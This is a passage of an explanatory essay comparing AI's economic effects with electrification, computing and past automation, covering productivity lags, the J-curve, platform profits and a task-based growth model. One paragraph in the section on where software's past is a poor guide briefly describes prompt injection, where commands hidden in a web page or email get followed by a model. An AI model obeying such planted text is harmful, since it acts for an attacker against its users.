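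Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is more cautious. In *Can AI make cutlery?*, Bailey (2026) counts a lag of eight decades before steam raised productivity and four for electricity. He accepts that AI is developing much faster, with each new model replaced after three or four months, but he doesn't think this shows how soon productivity will rise. The length of each lag also depends on the starting date. Bailey starts with Watt, but Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and starting there would make steam's lag nearly 14 decades. For AI, the starting date could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the breakthroughs in neural networks around 2012, or the first AI programs of the 1950s. The finding that lags have become shorter is therefore more reliable than any particular number of years.

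On Crafts's figures, electricity added about one percentage point a year to American growth in its best decade. If AI did the same today, growth would rise from about 2 percent a year to 3. That may be too low for AI, because Crafts assumed that individual motors brought no wider gains outside manufacturing, which was then about 30 percent of the economy, whereas AI is also useful in offices. If the whole economy gained the 2.4 points a year that manufacturing did, growth would reach about 4.4 percent. Either rate would be a historic boom but far short of explosive growth.

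### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, but they mostly miss the employee time it invests in retraining people, redesigning procedures or working out what a new technology is good for. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled how this omission affects measured productivity.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, and it moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Annual output falls from $10 million to $9 million, and since the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the 10 workers are building an asset, a better way of working, that costs the firm $1 million a year in lost output and doesn't appear in any official account.

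After two years the 10 workers go back to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm produces $10.5 million a year. Measured productivity jumps by almost 17 percent in one year. The firm has bought no new equipment, so the whole jump appears in the statistics as growth in total factor productivity. But the extra $500,000 a year is a 25 percent return on the $2 million of output the firm gave up. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

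The statistics make two separate mistakes here. They leave out something the firm produces while it builds the asset, and they later leave out something it uses. For a firm whose recorded labour and capital stay the same,

true growth of total factor productivity = measured growth + change in unrecorded investment − change in income from unrecorded assets,

with each change taken as a share of the previous year's recorded output. In the first year of the redesign, this gives −10 + 10 − 0 = 0 percent. In the year when the workers return, it gives 16.7 − 11.1 − 5.6 = 0 percent. The firm invested and earned a return, and its true total factor productivity never changed.

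In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of the error for computers and software. By their estimate, total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3 percent higher than the official figures showed at the end of 2004, and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year, much less than the fall of about 1.4 points in annual American productivity growth after 2005. The J-curve is therefore mainly a reason to be cautious about early figures, and correcting for it would not make a weak decade strong. The paper found that the effects for AI were still small in 2018, though growing.

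The J-curve is hard to test because disappointing figures always seem to fit it. A firm that wastes two years on a useless redesign has the same initial dip as one that is building something valuable. Data on individual firms are more informative than national totals because they show whether the same firms later recover. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data from 2025 in which most firms that adopted AI in industrial production went through short disruptions and then improved. That fits the J-curve, although firms that expected to benefit were presumably the first to adopt.

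The curve also doesn't show when the gains will arrive. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes a pattern of about 25 years of slow productivity growth followed by a decade of fast growth, first with the electric motor and the petrol engine and then with computers. If AI follows the same pattern starting from 2012, its boom would begin in the late 2030s. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks the economy may still be on the downward part of the curve but expects the gains to appear fairly soon.

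Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI's productivity gains have already started. In February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade, and wrote that the country was moving from investment into a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). His evidence was that the government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. He has also bet that productivity growth will average 1.8 percent over the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

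One good year is weak evidence, since productivity growth varies from year to year and employers can hire less for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder also points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. But he has at least committed to a number and a date, which the J-curve alone does not provide.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology people use, rather than a separate species or a superintelligence with a future of its own. Normal technologies can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet among them, and Narayanan has compared AI's eventual effect to that of the industrial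 revolution. They intend "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

The prediction is that AI will transform the economy over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reach it by separating the invention of AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. In later talks Narayanan divides use into early adoption and adaptation, which makes four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, gives each stage its own measure of progress and its own speed limits, with software as the example:

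| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the many details between a model and a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time it takes to learn, and safety |
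| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

On this view, a forecaster who watches only benchmark tests sees the fastest stage and misses the three that follow. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. Narayanan's team finds that AI agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their capability. The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that, now that developers have used most of the text on the internet for training, AI has to learn more by doing, which it can only do where people have put it to work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

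Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan speculates that if AI could reliably write huge programs, a billion people would have less reason to share one piece of software, and companies might make their own instead of buying it. Software firms would then have to find another business or close. He expects such changes to take decades, and in mid-2026 he thought they had not really begun, even among programmers.

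Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keeping AI a tool under human control, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect people to spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI. Narayanan compares a future office worker to a crane operator, who decides what goes where while the crane does the lifting. The writer Scott Alexander, among others, disputes that AI will stay a tool in this sense. AI could be hard to control even if it spreads slowly.

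Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, governments and firms have many chances to shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a modest claim that many people already accept. As evidence that technical progress is easier to predict than social change, they cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions about AI systems were remarkably accurate but whose predictions about the systems' effects on society mostly got the direction of change wrong.

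Put like this, the thesis is persuasive, but it no longer implies that the effects will take decades. Somebody could accept every step and still think the whole process will take five years. The long timescale comes from past technologies, above all from factories' adoption of electricity, so it is only as reliable as the comparison between those technologies and AI.

Narayanan later argued, in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, but he doubts that achieving it in a laboratory would be enough, because so many of the obstacles are elsewhere. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years.

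The condition is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If AI transformed the economy within ten years, defenders of the thesis could say either that it was wrong or that a discontinuity had occurred. It would help if they said in advance what would count as a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, but they give no probabilities.

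### Which causes of delay AI shares

The comparison with electricity is strongest on reorganisation. Factories gained little from attaching an electric motor to the old shafts and a great deal from changing their layout. Offices also have old arrangements that limit what they gain from new technology. Suppose a company takes ten working days to agree a contract, one for drafting and nine for approvals. If AI drafts the contract instantly and nothing else changes, the company saves 10 percent of the time. To save more, it has to decide which approvals it needs and who should give them, which may mean taking authority away from somebody. Such changes are slow for reasons that better AI models don't remove.

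Other causes of the delay were specific to electricity. Factories had to wait for power lines, while AI runs over existing networks. Data centres still take time to build, but customers don't have to build them. Toolmakers needed decades to redesign their lathes, whereas a software company can add AI to its product and send the update to every customer at once. Factory buildings last for generations, but most firms replace office software sooner. These differences all suggest a shorter lag for AI, in line with Crafts's trend.

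AI can also help organizations adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not draw up a new floor plan, an AI agent can write the code that connects two databases, read old records to find out how a department really works, and prepare training materials for its staff. In his keynote, Narayanan listed four barriers to AI's economic impact: unreliability, the difficulty of fitting models into existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. AI can clearly help with existing systems and perhaps with unwritten knowledge, but it can do much less about regulation, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature.

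He also said that reorganising work is not a job for AI companies alone, just as electric utilities weren't responsible for working out how factories should change. Devine's history suggests that this understates the utilities' role. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free, and it sold electricity by promising higher productivity. AI companies have the same incentive to help their customers change.

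Other differences favor slower adoption. Firms could easily tell whether a motor worked, but they have to check what AI produces. AI also changes faster than a firm can adjust to it. Engineers argued for about 30 years over whether each machine should have its own motor or share one with a group, but both sides were using much the same motors. A company that redesigns its procedures around the weaknesses of this year's AI may have to start again next year, so it could sensibly decide to wait.

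The comparison with electricity is weakest on whether AI could directly replace workers. Narayanan likens AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers to an electric motor driving a factory's old shaft, which he says did not work. It did work, but it saved little, because power was only about a twentieth of the cost of production. Wages are a far larger cost, roughly two thirds of national income. Halving the cost of power made a product 2.5 percent cheaper, while halving the cost of labour would make it about a third cheaper, even if the firm changed nothing else. The history of electrification therefore doesn't show that drop-in workers would bring small gains. Narayanan and Kapoor need the separate argument that AI cannot simply take over people's jobs, and electric motors are not evidence for or against that. Garfinkel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence*.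 He expects general-purpose technologies to transform societies gradually, but thinks that if AI replaced human labour in most areas, the closest precedents would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

If AI is like electricity, productivity should not rise much across the economy until firms reorganise their work. Electricity would be the wrong model if companies that only gave AI their old tasks gained as much as companies that had redesigned the work. The comparison also implies that new firms should benefit before old ones, as new factories did, because they have no old layout to protect. Economists can check both predictions with data on individual firms, without waiting 40 years.

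If a boom followed reorganisation but arrived within ten years, the electricity model would be right about the mechanism but wrong about the timescale. People who cite the same history of factory electrification already disagree about timing. Brynjolfsson thinks AI's productivity gains began to arrive in 2025, only three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Narayanan thinks the reorganisation that should precede them has barely started. If American productivity keeps growing at 2.7 percent a year until 2030 and other explanations fail, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to explain how so much of the gain came before adaptation. If growth falls back to 1.4 percent, Brynjolfsson will have announced the gains too early.

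## AI as the next stage of computing and software

Because AI is software that runs on chips, many people in the technology industry expect it to develop as the personal computer and the smartphone did. In both cases a new kind of machine appeared, programmers found uses for it, and a few companies became very rich. Economists make a related comparison between computers, which lowered the cost of arithmetic, and AI, which lowers the cost of prediction. Both comparisons are easier to check than the one between AI and electricity, because statisticians recorded much of computing's history as it happened.

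### From written code to plain English

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, presents a well-known version of this view in *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025), which divides software into three generations. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes every step in code. In Software 2.0, the programmer collects examples, and an optimising program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it handles the examples well. In Software 3.0, a person tells a large language model what to do in English.

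Karpathy calls the language model a new kind of computer because anyone can give it a different job by typing a new instruction. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a customer's review is favourable. A programmer could write rules that look for words like "great" and "broken", or train a network on thousands of reviews that people have labelled, but either program could do only that one job. With a language model, somebody just asks the question and perhaps adds a few examples.

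Karpathy expects the newer kinds of software to replace much of the older code, as he saw happen at Tesla. The company's driving system began as a large body of hand-written code with some neural networks for recognising images. As the networks improved, engineers deleted code, including the parts that combined pictures from several cameras. But one driving system is weak evidence about software in general. A payroll program has exact rules to follow, and a company gains little by replacing them with a network that is usually but not always right. Karpathy himself advises students to learn all three kinds of software, since each has its strengths.

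### Utility, chip factory or operating system

Karpathy also compares the companies that train language models to electric utilities, because they spend heavily on a model, as a power company does on its grid, and then charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. When several leading models failed at about the same time in June 2025, people who relied on them could not work, and Karpathy called it an "intelligence brownout". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people will buy intelligence "on a meter".

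Like chip factories, the same companies need huge amounts of capital and closely guarded know-how, although Karpathy thinks software is harder to defend against imitators. He prefers a third comparison, with operating systems such as Windows. The model acts as the processor, and the text it can take in at once acts as working memory. Other companies build applications on top. There are a few closed systems and an open alternative, like Linux.

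He thinks this new computer is at about the stage computers had reached in the 1960s. Computers then cost so much that many people shared one through terminals, much as people today share models in distant data centres. Typing to a chatbot reminds him of typing commands into a terminal before windows and icons existed. But governments were the first to use computers, for jobs such as calculating ballistics, whereas ordinary people got language models early and ask them how to boil an egg.

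Karpathy uses these comparisons together, but they lead to different forecasts:

| Comparison | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Customers switch easily, and prices fall towards the cost of supply | A supplier raises prices and keeps its customers |
| Chip factory | One or two firms stay ahead and earn most of the profit | Cheaper rivals catch up within months |
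| Operating system | Applications tie customers to a few platforms | Applications run equally well on any model |
| 1960s shared computer | AI moves from data centres to people's own machines | The most useful models go on needing data centres |

One of Karpathy's examples makes AI models look more like a utility than an operating system. Users of Cursor, an application for writing code, can switch its underlying model from a menu. Moving a Windows program to a Mac has usually taken much more work, which helped protect Microsoft from competition.

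### Who earns the profits

The technology analyst Benedict Evans treats AI as the latest platform, meaning a technology on which other companies build their products. In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) counts a new platform every 10 to 15 years: mainframes, personal computers, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. Each time, investment and new companies move to the new platform, and the old leader may lose its importance, as Microsoft did when smartphones arrived. According to a summary of his interview with Farnam Street, he considers AI the biggest such shift since the iPhone, but not as big as electricity. On this view, AI will upend the technology industry but affect everyone else less.

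The company that supplies a platform doesn't always earn the most from it. Microsoft made a fortune from personal computers. Mobile networks are a trillion-dollar industry and carry a huge amount of traffic, but the profits from the applications that use them go to other companies. Evans thinks AI models look more like the networks.

A major reason is that using a model costs money every time. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a large model needs computing power for each answer. If a company spends F on a product and then c a year on each of n customers, its average cost per customer in the first year is

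F/n + c.

Suppose a software company has fixed costs of $100 million and spends almost nothing to serve each additional customer. Its cost per customer is $10 with 10 million customers and $1 with 100 million. If an AI company has the same fixed costs but also spends $50 on computing for each customer, its cost per customer is $60 with 10 million customers and $51 with 100 million. More customers can't bring that cost below $50, so size gives an AI company less of an advantage over smaller rivals than it gives an ordinary software company.

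Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur develop this argument in *Up the Stack* (2026), starting from a result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. If two firms sell identical products and can each supply the whole market, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. Neither then recovers its startup costs. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies make models of similar quality at similar cost, customers can compare the models on hundreds of public tests, and routing software makes it easy to change supplier.

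They estimate how much revenue the AI industry would need to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that investors may put into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a thin net profit margin of 5 percent, recovering it in five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's present GDP. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines all ended up with thin margins, though one of Narayanan's colleagues, Mihir Kshirsagar, attributes those in the first three mainly to regulation. If he is right, their history is less relevant to AI, which governments regulate more lightly.

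*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the argument with sales data from Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models. The price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, and the most popular model usually kept its lead for only a few months. By 2025, no company dominated AI the way Microsoft had dominated PC software.

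Customers don't treat AI models as interchangeable. Open models, which any company can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites average prices of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Yet open models consistently had less than 30 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service designed to make switching between models easy. Its customers should be among the quickest to choose the cheaper option. Either the tests don't measure something customers care about, such as reliability, or switching is harder than it seems. A large enough saving can outweigh either problem. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

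Companies increasingly use several AI suppliers but divide their work unevenly between them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of large companies using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still gave one of them over 90 percent of their work. Suppliers can affect prices even when they get little or no work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models hold down the price of closed ones mainly because customers could switch to them. Individuals seem less attached to a single supplier. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent of 170 active users had used at least two AI assistants.

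Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape low profits by selling complete products. A product can store a customer's documents, past conversations and ways of working, which are hard to move. The extreme case is an AI "digital worker" that joins every team and learns what nobody has written down. Unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere, replacing the digital worker means losing it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) likewise predicts that dependence on one supplier will be strongest where a company has built its product around a particular model, and weakest where routing software lets it substitute another.

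The utility comparison therefore works best for plain access to a model, while a company that hands its records and procedures to an AI product is closer to a Windows customer. So far the second case is mostly a forecast. Narayanan and Kapur concede that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed and that other attempts to build a marketplace around a model have not yet locked customers in. If suppliers are interchangeable, most of the economic gains would go to the people and firms that use AI, but lock-in would let a few suppliers take more of those gains by raising prices.

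### Cheap arithmetic and cheap prediction

Economists have a version of the computing comparison that applies to AI's users as well as its makers. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) starts from the principle that when something useful becomes much cheaper, people use more of it, including for tasks where they never used it before. Its complements, the things people use along with it, become more valuable, and its substitutes become less valuable.

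Computers made arithmetic cheaper. People first used them for problems that were already arithmetic, then found ways to turn other problems into arithmetic. Photography, for example, used to depend on chemistry. Once cameras could record pictures as numbers, demand rose for digital camera parts and fell for film chemicals. On this account, AI makes prediction cheaper in the same way, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. Diagnosing a patient and estimating whether a borrower will repay are both predictions in this sense.

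Consider a lender that earns $100 on a good small loan and loses $150 on a bad one. Half of the applicants are good, but it can't tell which. Lending to everyone loses an average of $25 per applicant, so it refuses them all. Now suppose an assessor can classify applicants correctly 80 percent of the time, whether they are good or bad. If the lender accepts only those the assessor approves, it earns

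0.5 × 0.8 × $100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $150 = $25 per applicant.

If the assessor costs $40 per applicant, the lender still refuses everyone. If AI makes an equally accurate prediction for $1, the lender earns $24 per applicant, so the lower price alone leads it to enter a market it had avoided.

The example also shows why data become more valuable as assessments get cheaper. Suppose better records would raise accuracy to 95 percent, which makes the prediction worth $43.75. When an assessment cost $40, those records would have raised the lender's profit per applicant from nothing to $3.75. When it costs $1, they raise that profit from $24 to $42.75, a gain of $18.75, or five times as much.

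Judgement, in this framework, means deciding how much each outcome matters. If the lender decides that a bad loan costs $500 once it counts the harm to the borrower or to its own reputation, lending on the 80 percent prediction loses $10 per applicant, and it should go back to refusing everyone. When the lender refused every small loan automatically, nobody had to think hard about this figure. Now that prediction is cheap, the figure matters for every application. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Gans expects human judgement to become more valuable for this reason, and human skill at prediction to become less valuable.

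The framework is good for identifying where a fall in price will change behaviour, but not how fast. It also relies on dividing every task into data, prediction, judgement, action and outcome. When the blog Digitopoly published the essay, one reader asked what evidence supported that division. That question has become harder to answer since 2016, because a language model can both draft the loan agreement and recommend how cautious the lender should be. If AI can predict what an experienced manager would decide, much of judgement becomes another kind of prediction. Human judgement then keeps its value only where people are still better at it or somebody has to take responsibility.

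### What cheap computing did to productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s and stayed slow while firms bought more computers. This became known as Solow's paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

Part of the answer is that computers, like electric motors before them, were at first too small a share of the economy's equipment to make much difference. Nicholas Crafts estimates that computing and communications added about one percentage point more to annual growth in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s. Firms also had to reorganise, which produces the J-curve described in the last section. Supermarkets began using barcodes in 1974, and automated stock control eventually let American stores carry about five times as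 many products, according to Evans. This gave shoppers more choice, a benefit that productivity statistics measure poorly.

But the boom ended after about a decade, even though chips kept improving. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Over 50 years, that is a doubling every 1.9 years. American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, so it rose only 2.7-fold in the same period. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

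Payments for the use of computers followed a similar pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), using a different measure, reports a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 percent of GDP, then a fall to about 2 percent. The shares fell even as computers spread widely, because the price of computers fell faster than their use grew.

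If the price of computing falls 20 percent in a year and people use 22 percent more of it, total spending falls by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti take the long decline in spending as a sign that extra computing is a poor substitute for the other things production needs. AI could follow the same path, becoming essential to almost every firm while earning a small part of national income. Early data on AI are consistent with this. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider cuts a model's price, its sales rise by a slightly larger percentage than the price fell. Some of those sales probably come from rivals, so total market spending may well fall. However, these are short-run estimates, and better models also create new demand.

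This doesn't prove that computers had little effect. Transistor counts measure capacity, much of which sits idle or is used to render sharper images, and no one knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. Jones suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that inventions such as electricity and the computer may have kept growth from falling below 2 percent. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software products and software research.

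If AI matched computing's best years, it might raise growth by about one percentage point for a decade. That is close to the figure for electricity's best decade and would not amount to explosive growth. In a May 2026 talk, Jones nevertheless said he believed AI would bring much greater changes between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Where software's past is a poor guide

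Trained systems fail in ways that written code does not. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line in an ordinary program. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Karpathy described models that outperformed people on some difficult problems yet ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Developers can train a particular mistake away, but success on a thousand test questions doesn't guarantee success on the next one, even if it looks easier.

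Models can also confuse information with instructions. An attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may follow it. A well-written payroll program wouldn't treat the text of an invoice as a command. Firms therefore have to keep checking an AI system's work long after they would have stopped checking an ordinary program, which adds to the cost of each use. Karpathy proposes building applications that show users exactly what the model has changed and give them an "autonomy slider" to set how much it may do alone. This can work well for a few lines of code, but it saves much less time when checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

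The biggest difference is that software has never developed itself. Engineers have long used computers to design chips and to translate code into a form that machines can run, but throughout the improvement in computing since the 1970s, people decided what to build and wrote the programs. Jones thinks AI agents could plausibly write most code within a decade, and that people could then use them to develop better algorithms and chips, which would produce better agents. If that happened, the past pace of computing would be a poor guide to AI's future pace. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that a company will pull far ahead of its rivals in this way, but they accept that their analysis of profits would be largely irrelevant if one did.

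## AI as automation limited by the tasks it cannot do

Cheap computing raised output far less than the growth in computing power might suggest, because most work also involved tasks that computers could not do. Many economists see AI as the latest stage of automation and expect its effect on output to be limited in the same way. Jones calls the tasks that limit output "weak links". His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed and would have done so even with better engines or computers.

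In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. They use it to estimate how much of past growth came from automation, then to simulate the next few decades.

### The task model

In the model, total output comes from many tasks:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done.
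- α₁, α₂ and so on are weights for the importance of each task.
- Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better products.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because the elasticity, σ, stays the same however much the economy produces. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential.

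Either people or machines can do a given task:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Here Kᵢ is the capital and Lᵢ the hours of labour that firms devote to task i. One unit of capital does mᵢ units of the task, and an hour of labour does hᵢ. If capital costs r per unit and labour costs w per hour, one unit of the task costs r/mᵢ by machine and w/hᵢ by hand, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. For example, if a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, each check costs $3, so a firm will switch to software only when it costs less than $3 per invoice.

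A machine can therefore replace a person completely within a task, but no amount of one task can replace another. The effect is easiest to see when σ is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, and if Z is 1 the formula becomes

Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …).

If an economy has two equally important tasks, design and construction, and starts with one unit of each, its output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. If AI doubles the amount of design, output rises to 1/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1.33. Ten times as much design gives 1.82, and a hundred times as much gives 1.98. Output can never exceed 2, because there is still only one unit of construction. Design also gets so cheap that its share of spending falls, from half at the start to 9 percent when there is ten times as much of it. Spending on computers fell as a share of income for the same reason.

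### Why most of the gain comes from the last tasks

Suppose the tasks that account for a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, while the workers and machines on other tasks stay where they are. With σ at 0.5, output rises by the factor

1/(1 − s).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Automating half of all work would double output.

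The gain is larger if workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones. If all costs are wages and anyone can do any job, the same number of workers now covers a fraction 1 − s of the tasks, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. That multiplies output by 1/(1 − s) a second time, for a total factor of 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of work that becomes free | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
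|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times today's | 1.04 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Each time the remaining work halves, output doubles in the middle column and quadruples in the right-hand one. Going from no automation to 50 percent therefore multiplies output by the same factor as going from 98 to 99 percent. In absolute terms, the last tasks add far more output. Even with idle workers, automating the first half of all work adds the equivalent of one present-day economy, while going from 50 to 99 percent adds 98 more. At 100 percent, the formula sets no upper limit on output, although a real economy would run short of energy or materials.

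The results also depend heavily on σ. In general, the factor when freed workers stay idle is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They put cognitive work at half of what workers do, and so at about a third of GDP. If AI did all of this work for free, output would rise by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and more than threefold with 0.75. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

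The first of these figures is surprisingly small, partly because it assumes that half the workforce is idle. If those people moved into the remaining human jobs, the number of workers in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by nearly half with σ at 0.3, and would double with σ at 0.5. It would not reach the table's 2.25 times, because these workers cannot take over what machines already do. Office workers would need years to retrain as electricians or nurses, so the figures that assume idle workers are a better guide to the short run than to the long run.

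### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply the model to American private business from 1950 to 2023. Their first result is that automating a task does not immediately raise productivity. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so it saves no money at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do. If a machine improves by 3.6 percentage points a year more than the person it replaced, and wages and machine prices stay the same, after 20 years it does the task for about half what the person would cost.

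They therefore split the growth of total factor productivity as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at individual tasks, plus growth from other sources. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people do. Official statistics supply productivity growth, which averaged 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. To find the baseline and the gap, Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical office records.

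Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry. These were tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals, and they averaged the results. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

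When people concentrate on fewer tasks, labour becomes more productive even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, this effect is worth 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Output per hour, after an adjustment for changes in the labour share, grew by only 2.3 percent a year. That leaves −0.1 percent for the baseline, and the gap has to account for the rest:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

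The finding that people barely improved in 70 years leaves out gains from more schooling, which the official figures already remove. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate today is much better at writing an essay without a computer than one in 1950.

The gap was more than 3 percentage points in every industry they studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. They regard these as minimum figures because they assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. The assumption rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines, while tasks easy for people, such as walking, are often hard for machines.

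Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never used them for any new task. The machines would have made a third of all tasks extremely cheap. Firms would have spent a shrinking share of their money on those tasks, so further improvements would have mattered less and less. Productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. If firms had instead stopped automating new tasks in 1987, growth since then would have been 57 percent lower in car manufacturing but only 20 percent lower in computer manufacturing.

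These results depend on how well an AI tool can estimate past automation. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all productivity growth comes from the baseline instead. Changing σ matters less: a σ of 0.1 still gives a gap of 2.2 points and a loss of 57 percent. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. The gap was then at least 5 points, and freezing automation removed essentially all growth. Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave that February, *Past Automation and Future*, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The evidence shows that automation could have driven most growth, but it isn't good enough to establish the actual share.

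### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas for better machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks, so there is more output to spend on further research. But ideas get harder to find. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

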